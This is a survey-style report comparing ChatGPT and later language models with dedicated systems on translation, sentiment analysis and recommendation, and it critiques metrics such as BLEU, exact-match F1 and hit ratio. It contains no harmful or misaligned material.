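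| Direction | 50 sentences: ChatGPT / Google | 1,012 sentences: ChatGPT / Google |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 43.71 / 45.04 | 43.5 / 47.4 |
| English to German | 38.87 / 41.16 | 40.6 / 44.4 |
| Chinese to English | 24.73 / 31.66 | 26.4 / 33.5 |
| English to Chinese | 38.27 / 43.58 | 45.1 / 48.8 |
| Romanian to English | 44.95 / 50.12 | 41.8 / 48.0 |
| English to Romanian | 24.85 / 46.03 | 40.6 / 43.3 |

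In the larger test, ChatGPT's deficit hardly changed on Chinese to English, tripled from 1.3 points to 3.9 on German to English, and shrank from 21 points to less than 3 on English to Romanian. The model version and temperature also differed, so the sample is not the only possible cause, but no other direction changed nearly as much as English to Romanian. The 21-point gap, the first study's most dramatic result, almost certainly did not reflect ChatGPT's ability in Romanian.

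Peng and colleagues relied mainly on a different measure, COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation, given the source sentence and a reference translation. Because it was trained on human ratings, it can give credit for a synonym. On COMET, ChatGPT scored close behind Google in most directions (77.2 against 77.7 on German to English) and slightly ahead on English to Romanian (92.4 against 91.6). Adding a sentence that told ChatGPT it was a machine translation system raised its COMET scores a little in all eight directions they tested, though its BLEU scores did not always rise.

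The team also noticed a fault that one would not expect from a translation service. When translating between Chinese and Romanian, ChatGPT often added remarks of its own, such as a note that the translation might vary with context. The team removed these remarks before scoring, so the published scores are higher than the unedited output would have received.

In another early evaluation, Hendy and colleagues (2023) reached much the same conclusion as the Tencent team. Peng and colleagues summarise both studies as finding that ChatGPT was competitive with services such as Google Translate and Microsoft Translator on languages with plenty of text, but limited on those with little. Hendy and colleagues also found that including a few example translations in the prompt improved the results.

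### What professional translators mark

A more careful way to use human judgement is to have professional translators mark every error. The most common scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the translator highlights each error and records its type and severity. The main types are accuracy (the translation says something the source doesn't, or leaves something out) and fluency (the translation is ungrammatical or awkward). Each severity carries a weight, and the weights add up to a penalty, so a lower score is better. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, so a text with one major and two minor errors gets 7.

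Sutanto, Gatti De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Translation Engine*, applied all three kinds of measure to translations between Japanese and English. Despite its date, the paper belongs with the early studies because it tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It compares a simple prompt, which named only the two languages, with an enhanced prompt that also specified the field, style and tone. The BLEU and COMET scores are averages over five datasets of five documents each. For MQM, two professional translators marked three documents.

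| System | BLEU | COMET | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 25.07 | 0.867 | 84.50 |
| GPT-3.5, enhanced prompt | 25.45 | 0.868 | 83.17 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 25.68 | 0.866 | 95.83 |
| GPT-4, enhanced prompt | 23.32 | 0.853 | 103.25 |
| Commercial system A | 26.21 | 0.843 | 96.25 |
| Commercial system B | 33.01 | 0.865 | 83.67 |

System B scored far higher than every version of ChatGPT on BLEU, but it was about level with GPT-3.5 on COMET and on the translators' penalties.

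A sentence from their news data shows what BLEU misses. Someone tastes a new dish and praises its *tai* stock. *Tai* means sea bream, but the spelling in the source can also mean Thailand. Five of the six systems, including both commercial ones, wrote "Thai" broth, stock or soup. Only GPT-4 with the enhanced prompt chose the fish, with "snapper soup". The reference has "sea bream", so BLEU counts "Thai" and "snapper" as equally wrong. For a translator, "Thai" is an accuracy error that misleads the reader, while "snapper" is acceptable or nearly so.

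With the simple prompt, GPT-4's MQM penalty for fluency was less than half that of GPT-3.5 (11.83 against 26.00), but its penalty for accuracy was much higher (82.67 against 55.67). Jiao and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, had found the fewest errors of every kind in GPT-4's output. Three documents are too few to say which result is more typical.

### Language models in the yearly competition

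The largest human evaluations take place at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers collect recent texts that systems are unlikely to have seen in training, research teams and companies submit translations, and people rate them. The subtitles of the organisers' reports suggest how their view of large language models (LLMs) changed. The 2023 subtitle was "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". The subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) was "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

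By 2025 the organisers complained that the tests had become too easy. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) therefore used a program that estimates difficulty to pick harder documents. They evaluated 60 systems, including popular online translation services. Raters used MQM for two language pairs and a quicker scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the others. In ESA, the rater marks errors as minor or major without naming their type, then scores the passage from 0 to 100.

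Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best system overall and came out ahead of the other models in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. Each reference is one translator's work on one commission, and quality varies, so this result doesn't mean that machines had overtaken good translators in the other nine.

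Automatic scores and human ratings also disagreed clearly in the 2025 competition. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, yet human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. The organisers had already warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores may favour systems that generate several candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. Such a system picks the candidate with the highest score, which isn't always the one a reader would prefer. Learned metrics fixed BLEU's trouble with synonyms, but developers can tune their systems to score well on them.

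### The results of 2026

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate nearly every system submitted that year, so that automatic scores could no longer eliminate any. The systems also had to follow instructions about style or terminology, and raters would judge translations of spoken material against the original video.

Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the human scores for 16 language pairs from the published ratings. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries. The six strongest competing systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT. In a comparison on 4,912 passages, their scores were within about three points of each other. Some of these systems use more than a single model. For example, the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page describes Wayfinder as an agent that combines several translations and checks the result.

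The human lead needs some qualification, because human translations existed for only six of the 16 pairs and raters didn't see every system on the same passages. Post-edited translations, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, ranked eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over passages and second when they averaged over documents. A spoken document counts as one passage and a software document as up to 37, so averaging over passages gives speech much less weight.

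Speech and social media posts are still harder for machines to translate than plain text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshots. Speech was also the hardest material in 2025, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors.

General language models now rank at the top in translating ordinary written text in major languages, which settles the question that Jiao and colleagues asked in 2022. Older tests no longer separate the best models. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a Cohere translation model, says the leading systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, a test of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects.

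### Automatic judges and the wrong language

Kanojia and colleagues found a failure of automatic scoring by accident. They needed reference translations for language pairs that had none, so they used seven models to produce up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents, then selected the best version of each with learned metrics that use only the source and the translation. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the selected texts as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Of 198 documents that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Of 198 that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had scored fluent text in a neighbouring language above a correct translation.

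Even after the team removed the wrong-language texts, human raters disagreed with the metric used for the final selection. TranslateGemma, a smaller model specialised in translation, scored highest of the seven models on the metric. But human raters gave the translations selected from TranslateGemma an average of 54.1, compared with 80.9 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. TranslateGemma's documents were not harder, since Gemini's own competition entry scored almost the same on both groups.

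Many researchers now use a large language model as the judge instead. The Cohere team did so because it found that older learned metrics no longer agreed well with people. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) compares several models in this role and finds that none is best overall. Some GPT models catch more of the errors, Claude Opus 4.6 raises fewer false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3.2 marks more than twice as many errors as a human annotator. Such judges can also rank systems wrongly. The judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) placed post-edited translations first and human translation from scratch in the middle of the table, with an average rank of 13.3, while human raters had put translation from scratch at the top.

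### Languages that remain difficult

Kanojia and colleagues report how far their own translations scored below the six strongest systems in each language. Adding that gap to their scores gives the six systems' average. The figures below are for translation from English, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Into | Average of the six strongest systems |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 88.5 |
| Ukrainian | 84.6 |
| Thai | 84.3 |
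| Indonesian | 82.6 |
| Armenian | 82.2 |
| Kazakh | 81.5 |
| Belarusian | 76.5 |

Different people rated each language, so small differences between languages are not meaningful. But Armenian and Kazakh are now rated nearly as high as Indonesian, which has far more text online. Belarusian, which also has little text online, still lags behind, even with the strongest systems. In 2023, ChatGPT's results for such languages were the main reason for calling it limited.

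Smaller models still need much more improvement. Kanojia and colleagues found that the best single system with downloadable weights produced 116 of its 3,277 documents in the wrong language, compared with 24 for the best closed system. The seven languages in the table also all have millions of speakers. In 2026, WMT added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which have far fewer, and one team described its paper on Ladin and Ligurian as an exercise in "Learning the Limits of LLM Adaptation".

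## Sentiment analysis compared with trained classifiers

Sentiment analysis means identifying the opinion or feeling a text expresses. It looks much easier to score than translation because, in its simplest form, the answer is one of two words. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on this form and on six other tasks, most of which require more than choosing between two words. They concluded that it could already serve as a "universal and well-behaved sentiment analyzer".

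The team used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 at temperature 0 on 17 datasets. For most tasks, it asked ChatGPT to propose three prompts, as Jiao and colleagues had done, then tried them on about 50 training examples and kept the best. The replies had no fixed format, so the researchers recorded the answers by hand. They compared ChatGPT with the best published systems, where these existed, and with a more ordinary baseline, which for three of the tasks was BERT fine-tuned on each dataset's training examples.

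### Seven tasks on one sentence

An invented camera review can illustrate all seven tasks: "This camera has a better zoom than my old A80, and I was thrilled because it came early."

| Task | What the system must return | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment | Positive or negative | Positive |
| Aspect sentiment | The sentiment towards a feature named in the question, here the zoom | Positive |
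| Aspect extraction | Every feature the writer judges, with the sentiment | (zoom, positive) |
| Comparison detection | Whether the writer compares products | Yes |
| Comparison extraction | The two products, the feature and the verdict | (this camera, my old A80, zoom, better) |
| Emotion cause | The clause that explains an emotion named in the question | "because it came early" |
| Emotion and cause | Both clauses | "I was thrilled", "because it came early" |

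ChatGPT did well when it could choose from a short list of labels and badly when it had to find and name things itself.

| Task and texts | Items | ChatGPT | Trained baseline | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment, film reviews | 872 | 93.12 | 95.47 | 97.50 |
| Aspect sentiment, restaurants | 1,119 | 83.85 | 83.94 | 89.54 |
| Aspect sentiment, laptops | 632 | 76.42 | 77.85 | 83.70 |
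| Aspect extraction, restaurants | 496 | 69.14 | 77.75 | 78.68 |
| Aspect extraction, laptops | 339 | 49.11 | 66.05 | 70.32 |
| Comparison detection, cameras | 661 | 74.89 | 93.04 | – |
| Comparison extraction, cameras | 341 | 9.10 | 34.41 | – |
| Emotion cause | 100 | 74.01 | 69.46 | – |
| Emotion and cause | 100 | 52.44 | 65.20 | – |

The first three rows are accuracies and the rest are F1 scores. ChatGPT's score drops from 93 to 9 partly because random guessing would get about half of the film reviews right and almost none of the comparisons. Its score as a percentage of the baseline's is more informative. This was 98% on film reviews, 74% on laptop extraction and 26% on comparison extraction.

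ChatGPT also had a weakness on aspect sentiment that the near-ties don't show. On restaurants, its accuracy was almost the same as BERT's, but its macro F1 was 70.57 against 75.28, so it must have done worse on a less common label, probably "neutral". For example, one laptop owner had replaced the hard drive with a faster one and recommended the new drive. The gold label for the old drive was neutral, but ChatGPT gave a different one.

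ChatGPT scored 4.5 points higher than the trained system at finding the cause of a known emotion, but on 100 documents that lead could easily be due to chance. When ChatGPT had to find the emotion as well, the prompt asked only for the strongest emotion and its most suitable cause. This would have lowered its score wherever the annotators had recorded more than one emotion-cause pair.

### Exact-match scoring

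For the extraction tasks, Wang and colleagues used exact matching, the usual rule in this field. An answer counts only if every part of it is identical to the gold answer. The score is a micro F1, which pools the answers from all sentences before calculating:

micro F1 = 2 × matches / (answers returned + gold answers)

One laptop review reads "Runs real quick." The gold answer was (Runs, positive), and ChatGPT answered (Speed, positive). Most readers would accept ChatGPT's answer, and many would prefer it, but it doesn't match the gold answer. Scored on its own, the sentence gets 2 × 0 / (1 + 1) = 0, the same as if ChatGPT had called the laptop slow.

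Extra answers also lower the score. Another reviewer called a laptop super fast and praised its graphics. ChatGPT listed both speed and graphics as positive, but the annotators had recorded only the graphics, so its answer scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67.

Comparison extraction is affected most because all four parts have to match. If each part matched 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer would match only 24% of the time. ChatGPT also lost points for reversing comparisons. In one case it answered that the SD800 camera was better than the SD700, while the gold answer was that the SD700 was worse than the SD800.

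### Marking the answers again by hand

The researchers suspected that good answers were being marked wrong under exact matching, so they checked ChatGPT's extraction answers by hand. They deleted extra answers that were reasonable but missing from the gold labels. They accepted terms with slightly wrong boundaries, such as "processor" for "i5 processor", and paraphrases such as "Speed" for "Runs". ChatGPT's score rose from 49.11 to 72.77 on laptops, from 69.14 to 83.86 on restaurants and from 9.10 to 51.28 on comparisons. All three new scores beat those of the trained systems.

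However, the team applied these rules only to ChatGPT, and it concedes that the marking was very lenient and may be unfair to the baselines. BERT would have gained little from the rule on paraphrases, because it labels words in the sentence and can't paraphrase, but the other two rules would have raised its score. The rule on extra answers is especially generous, since a system could list every possible feature and lose no marks for the reasonable ones. The markers also knew they were reading ChatGPT's answers. The new scores are good evidence that exact matching understated ChatGPT's ability, but they don't show that it was better than BERT.

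A fairer remedy is to loosen the scoring for every system. *From Annotation to Adaptation* (2025) proposes counting two terms as a match when their similarity reaches a set threshold. A threshold of 1 gives exact matching, while one near 0 would match unrelated terms, so researchers still have to choose a sensible value.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had three annotators check 150 answers from language models in three ways. In the first, an annotator compared the model's answer with the gold label without knowing which was which. In the second, the annotator judged the answer against the dataset's full annotation rules, and in the third, the annotator judged it against the prompt alone. The percentages are the shares of sentences with an acceptable answer.

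| Way of marking | Feature and sentiment | Plus opinion words | Plus category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison: as good as the gold label or better | 43% | 27% | 10% |
| Annotation rules | 58% | 58% | 27% |
| Prompt alone | 68% | 63% | 40% |

Judging answers by the prompt alone avoids penalizing the model for breaking conventions the prompt didn't state, but it raised acceptance by only 5 to 13 points. The annotators still rejected about a third of the simplest answers and most of the four-part ones. Although the sample is small, with 30 to 60 sentences per column, the results, especially the blind comparison, suggest that the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole gap.

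### Negation and unfamiliar subjects

A trained classifier often does worse on texts that differ from its training examples. Wang and colleagues tested this first with negation ("not fast") and speculation ("should be fast"). On film reviews selected for words such as "never" or "might", ChatGPT and BERT tied at 90.68% for negation and 92.05% for speculation. On aspect sentiment, ChatGPT beat BERT by 79.66% to 70.93% on restaurant reviews with negation and by 72.73% to 60.25% on laptop reviews. Only the aspect results therefore support the paper's general statement that ChatGPT handles such sentences more accurately.

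BERT did better than ChatGPT on opinions that a writer only implies, such as "I know real Indian food and this wasn't it". On restaurant reviews of this kind, BERT's macro F1 was 65.54 and ChatGPT's was 56.31.

The researchers then took 30 examples from each of ten datasets, on subjects from hotels and books to finance and medicine. For each dataset, they trained BERT on the other nine and tested it on the one left out. ChatGPT's average accuracy on aspect sentiment was 77.67%, compared with 69.67% for BERT trained this way. ChatGPT nearly equalled BERT models trained on the same subject they were tested on, which averaged 77.78%.

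ChatGPT's eight-point lead comes entirely from two datasets. The BERT trained on nine subjects got only 31% right on financial headlines and 39% on tweets about COVID-19. On the other eight datasets, it averaged 78.3%, slightly ahead of ChatGPT's 76.7%. A BERT trained only on restaurant reviews got 76% on the same financial headlines, so the subject alone can't explain the low score, and something may have gone wrong in the training on nine datasets. The best BERT trained on a single subject averaged 72.78%, about five points behind ChatGPT.

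The nine-subject BERT scored higher than ChatGPT on aspect extraction, with an F1 of 47.66 to ChatGPT's 36.55. ChatGPT scored only 3.92 on the COVID-19 tweets, and re-marking by hand raised this to just 9.88. A researcher with a new subject and no labelled data could therefore reasonably have used ChatGPT to judge sentiment towards a known feature, but would have had to be much more careful when using it to find the features.

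### What solved examples and reasoning steps changed

Solved examples in the prompt improved ChatGPT's scores, though only moderately for extraction. An improvement would be expected if ChatGPT had lost points because it didn't know the annotators' conventions.

| Prompt for aspect extraction | Restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 69.14 | 49.11 |
| 3 examples | 69.70 | 52.90 |
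| 9 examples | 70.37 | 56.43 |
| 9 examples with reasoning steps | 64.98 | 50.19 |
| 3 examples, 15 answers combined by vote | 73.22 | 55.01 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 77.75 | 66.05 |

For one review, ChatGPT first answered "computer performance", a phrase that doesn't occur in the text. After seeing a few examples, it gave the reference answer, "performance". For aspect sentiment, giving it 27 examples raised macro F1 by about 7 points on restaurant reviews and about 10 on laptop reviews.

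Examples that spelled out the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's scores, although Qin and colleagues had found that step-by-step reasoning greatly improved its performance on school mathematics. Wang and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the task. Reasoning may not help much in predicting which words an annotator marked.

The trained model did much worse than ChatGPT when both had equally few examples to learn from. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten examples per sentiment in its prompt and fine-tuned T5, another fairly small language model, on examples sampled in the same way. On restaurant extraction, ChatGPT scored 63.30 and T5 scored 44.07. T5 needed roughly five to ten times as much data to catch up.

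### The wider comparison and a weaker baseline

Zhang and colleagues tested a May 2023 version of ChatGPT on 13 tasks and 26 datasets, using up to 500 items from each dataset. When they trained T5 on all the available examples, the pattern was much the same as in the earlier study. ChatGPT averaged 78.24 on classification and T5 averaged 80.65. On extraction, ChatGPT averaged 37.09 and T5 averaged 61.06. ChatGPT was slightly ahead on three of the four datasets with only positive and negative labels. When business reviews were sorted into five grades instead of two, it fell behind, scoring 52.4% to T5's 65.6%.

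On one extraction dataset, ChatGPT appears to beat T5 with a score of 75.80. This is probably an error, because ChatGPT scored 56 to 59 on the same dataset when it was given examples, and examples helped it on the other three datasets of this kind. Correcting the figure would widen the average gap by about two points.

On hate speech detection, ChatGPT scored 50.92 and T5 scored 46.94, both close to the 48.00 for random labels. The older text-davinci-003 scored 67.79. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences had made ChatGPT oversensitive to offensive language.

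ChatGPT looks much better when compared with weaker tools. *Leveraging ChatGPT As Text Annotation Tool For Sentiment Analysis* (Belal, She and Wong, 2023) compared it with tools that add up scores from a list of positive and negative words. Like ChatGPT, these tools need no training data, but they are far weaker than BERT. ChatGPT got 67% of football tweets right, and the best word-list tool got 47%. On 2,000 Amazon reviews, the figures were 94% and 69%. The 94% leaves out 58 reviews that ChatGPT called neutral or couldn't judge, and counting these as errors lowers it to about 91%.

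### Fine-tuned and prompted models in 2026

Classifying a whole review as positive or negative is now a nearly solved problem. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old models, were given only an instruction and were competitive with trained classifiers, sometimes beating them. Researchers still compare prompting with training, but mostly on extraction.

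In *Prompting Is All You Need*, Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on two of the restaurant datasets that Zhang and colleagues had used. The task is to extract the feature, its category, the opinion words and the sentiment.

| System | 2015 restaurants | 2016 restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, instruction only | 10.46 | 14.02 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, ten examples per category | 30.92 | 40.15 |
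| Gemma 4, instruction only | 34.28 | 41.15 |
| Gemma 4, 100 examples | 54.94 | 62.51 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 51.04 | 60.39 |
| Gemma 4, fine-tuned | 56.78 | 66.49 |

Gemma 4 with 100 examples beat the fine-tuned T5, which was trained on hundreds. Fine-tuning Gemma 4 still gave the best results. Hellwig and colleagues put the gap between the two Gemma 4 results at one to three points, but it is 4.0 in the last column and 4.8 on a three-part version of the same task.

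Their method asks the model for the answer with its parts in every possible order, then takes a vote among the answers the model was most confident about. It also restricts the model to terms copied from the sentence, so it cannot reply "Speed" for "Runs". On the 2015 data, this restriction added more than seven points when the model had only an instruction, but less than half a point when it had 100 examples, apparently because the examples had already taught it to copy.

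The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so the team couldn't try it on the strongest closed models. Other researchers have tested such models on extraction, with mixed results. In *SemEval-2026 Task 3*, a competition organised by Yu, Becker and colleagues (2026), the best English extraction system used Gemini 3.0 Pro with similar training examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned models won on Russian and Ukrainian. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports an F1 of only 25.2 for gpt-5.2 on 1,000 artificial course reviews when the prompt contained only an instruction. Adding three to five examples lowered the score slightly.

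### How far people agree with each other

Annotators also disagree about which words to mark, and no system can be expected to match labels on which people differ. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had several groups label German restaurant reviews. The first column below shows results for identifying only a category, such as food or service, and the sentiment. The second shows results for identifying the exact words as well. For people, the figures are agreement (F1) between annotators in the same group, and for models they are scores against the experts' final labels.

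| | Category and sentiment | Exact words as well |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, before discussion | 87.2 | 72.2 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 |
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 32.4 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 78.3 | – |
| Gemma 3, 50 examples | 86.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The students' figure in the first column is low partly because two of them misread the guidelines and marked a category as neutral whenever a review didn't mention it.

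The fine-tuned Llama had not necessarily reached the level of an expert, even though its 71.5 is almost equal to the experts' 72.2. The experts discussed their disagreements before fixing the final labels. If each expert was right in about half of those disagreements, each would have scored about (72.2 + 100) / 2 = 86 against the final labels. By this rough estimate, an expert would also have lost about half of the 28.5 points that Llama lost. The same calculation for the first column gives an expert about 94, which is again about half as many points lost as the model.

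Disagreement explains much less of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models, because the experts' labels were the same for both. Gemma 3 with 50 examples and the fine-tuned Llama scored about the same when they only had to name a category, but were eight points apart when they also had to pick the annotators' exact words. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in size and origin. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning now helps mostly by teaching a model where annotators start and end a phrase, a level of precision that few people would need to find out what diners thought of the food.

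Some extraction tasks remain hard for other reasons. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *DimABSA*, the paper behind the competition's review data, that two annotators agreed at 0.70 on the feature, category and opinion words in English restaurant reviews, and at 0.64 in laptop reviews. The winning system scored 0.65 on restaurants but only 0.42 on laptops. The competition deducted points for misjudging how strong a feeling was, which makes both scores somewhat lower than a plain F1 but can't explain why laptops came out so much worse. A likelier reason is that the laptop data have 148 categories, many of them rare, while five categories cover 98% of the restaurant data.

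## Recommendation tested on records of past purchases

A recommender system suggests products, films or songs that a person may like. Annotators can't write down the correct suggestion in advance, as they can with a sentiment label, because only the person who receives a suggestion knows whether it was good. So researchers usually hide something a person bought or rated in the past and check whether the system predicts it. *Is ChatGPT a Good Recommender?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT this way on Amazon shopping records.

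### Five tasks and one hundred records

The team tested gpt-3.5-turbo on five tasks, using 100 records from the Beauty section of a collection of Amazon reviews. The model had to predict how many stars a shopper would give a product, name the next product in the shopper's history, choose ten products from a list of 100, explain why a shopper would like a product, and shorten a review to a few words.

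Most recommender systems identify products by number and learn which ones the same people tend to buy. The researchers instead gave ChatGPT product titles, such as "John Frieda JFHA5 Hot Air Brush, 1.5 inch". The model could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, so they limited the purchase history to ten products and the solved examples to three, or to one when the prompt also included a list of candidate products.

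The whole catalogue would not fit into a prompt either, so for the next-product task ChatGPT had to write titles without seeing what was on sale. Some of its titles did not exist in the data. To make the answers possible to score, the team used the language model BERT to turn each title into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then replaced ChatGPT's title with the catalogue title whose numbers were most similar. The replacement may be a product different from the one ChatGPT described.

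### Hit ratio and NDCG

The hit ratio at 10 is the share of shoppers for whom the hidden product appears among the system's first ten suggestions. It doesn't matter where in the ten it appears. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also takes account of the position. When there is only one right product and it stands at rank r, the score for that shopper is

NDCG at 10 = 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r is 10 or less, and 0 otherwise

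The result for a system is the average over all shoppers, as in this invented example:

| Shopper | Rank of the hidden product | Hit at 10 | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 0.32 |
| D | not in the first ten | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The two averages are equal only if every hit is at rank 1.

### Predicting stars and the next product

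ChatGPT's best result was in predicting star ratings. Error here is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. ChatGPT's error was 1.0751 when given examples of the shopper's earlier ratings and 1.4059 when given only an instruction. Matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns a short list of numbers for each shopper and product from past ratings, had an error of 1.1973.

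The published prompts explain much of the difference between ChatGPT's two scores. The zero-shot prompt gave only the product's title and category, and nothing about the shopper. The few-shot prompt listed four nail-art products that the shopper had bought, all rated 5.0, and asked for the rating of a fifth. Repeating the shopper's usual rating would be a sensible guess, but Liu and colleagues did not include that rule as a baseline, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT did more than that.

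On the next-product task, ChatGPT had no hits when given only an instruction. With solved examples, it scored 0.0135 on all four measures, the hit ratio and NDCG at 5 and at 10. These scores are consistent with a single hit, ranked first, in 74 usable answers (1/74 ≈ 0.0135). The paper points out that ChatGPT's NDCG at 5 was higher than the 0.0099 of GRU4Rec, a trained system. If ChatGPT had ranked that one product second, its NDCG at 5 would have been 0.0085, below GRU4Rec's.

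The best trained systems had hit ratios at 10 of about 0.065. At that rate, they would have found about five of the 74 products.

### Ten choices from one hundred candidates

In the third task, which the paper calls direct recommendation, the prompt listed 100 products, only one of which came from the shopper's record. Ten products chosen at random from the list would include that one 10% of the time. The bottom row of this table is this report's own calculation.

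| System | Hit ratio at 5 | Hit ratio at 10 | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleX, trained | 0.2247 | 0.3090 | 0.1711 |
| Matrix factorisation, trained | 0.1426 | 0.2573 | 0.1224 |
| ChatGPT, one solved example | 0.0349 | 0.0930 | 0.0398 |
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 0.0217 | 0.0652 | 0.0252 |
| Random choice | 0.0500 | 0.1000 | 0.0454 |

ChatGPT did slightly worse than random choice on every measure. Its better result, 9.3%, is consistent with 8 hits in 86 usable answers, while random choice would average 8.6. The test shows no ability above chance. A sample this small could miss a modest ability, but probably not one as large as that of the trained systems, which would have had about 20 or more hits in the same number of answers. Liu and colleagues correctly wrote that ChatGPT failed to surpass the trained systems, but a reader who doesn't know the chance rate could mistake 9.3%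 for a weak success.

The trained systems' scores must come from other records, probably a much larger set, because no fraction with a denominator of 100 or less rounds to 0.1426. The prompt may also have lowered ChatGPT's scores, because the published few-shot version told it to choose ten items and then, at the end, to recommend "the best item".

Every system scores higher when it ranks a short list of candidates than it would in a shop. P5, a language model trained for recommendation, had a hit ratio at 10 of 0.2300 on this task and 0.0645 on the next-product task, where it had to search the whole catalogue. *When Machines Speak* (2026) warns that ranking one correct item against a sample of other items, such as 99, can give overly optimistic results.

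The order of the candidate products affected the scores far more than anything ChatGPT knew about the shopper. When the team put the right product first, the scores were about ten times as high as when it shuffled the list. ChatGPT seems to have favoured whatever came first. A researcher who left the right product first could have reported a hit ratio of about 90% and wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was an excellent recommender.

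### Explanations that people preferred

The automatic scores and the human ratings gave opposite results on the two writing tasks. Liu and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations with reference texts by counting shared runs of words, as BLEU does for translations. ChatGPT scored zero on runs of four words when given only an instruction, while P5 scored 0.97 out of 100. But when four people ranked the explanations for 20 products, none ever put P5's first.

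| Ranked first by | ChatGPT | Reference text | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Evaluator 2 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Evaluator 3 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Evaluator 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Three of the four evaluators preferred ChatGPT's explanations to the reference texts, two of them by only 11 to 9. The paper reports averages of 62% for ChatGPT and 38% for the reference texts, but the four evaluators' results average 59% and 41%.

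The reference texts were also easy to beat. The reference explanations were sentences from customer reviews that mentioned a product feature, and nobody had written them to explain a recommendation. One example explanation given to ChatGPT was "it makes my hair greasy and gross". The reference summaries had a similar problem. For a review praising a soap that didn't dry out sensitive skin, the reference summary was "Soap", while ChatGPT wrote "Gentle, effective soap recommended." The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's summaries too. These ratings are fair evidence that ChatGPT wrote better short texts than P5, but they don't measure whether it could choose the right product.

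### A good suggestion can count as an error

One of the published prompts shows how hard the next-product task is. The shopper's history included a thickening conditioner, a hair dryer and a moisturiser, and the next product was a pink full-body exfoliator. A shop assistant who knew this history might have suggested a hairbrush or a sunscreen, and the shopper might have welcomed either. Both suggestions would have counted as errors because the shopper had not bought those products, though the shopper may never have seen them.

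Requests that several people answer give an idea of how many good suggestions such a test can miss. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used film requests from the discussion site Reddit, each with about five replies on average. Of the films suggested, 88% came from only one person. If a researcher treated one person's reply as the full set of right answers, most of the films that the others suggested would be counted as wrong.

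This affects every system in a comparison, but not equally. A system trained on a shop's records learns what its customers usually buy, including what the shop has promoted. ChatGPT may suggest something just as suitable that few of those customers ever came across. Tests on old records therefore measure how well a system predicts behaviour, which is useful to a shop. Finding out whether people like the suggestions requires studies that ask them.

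### Books, music and films

Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Recommender System*, used many more of the same kind of records. They tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the histories of 1,398 readers, 1,797 music listeners and 603 film viewers. They hid 20% of each dataset's records and asked ChatGPT for 50 recommendations per person, without giving it a list to choose from. For comparison, they tuned ten conventional recommender systems for each dataset and included two baselines, random suggestions and the most popular items.

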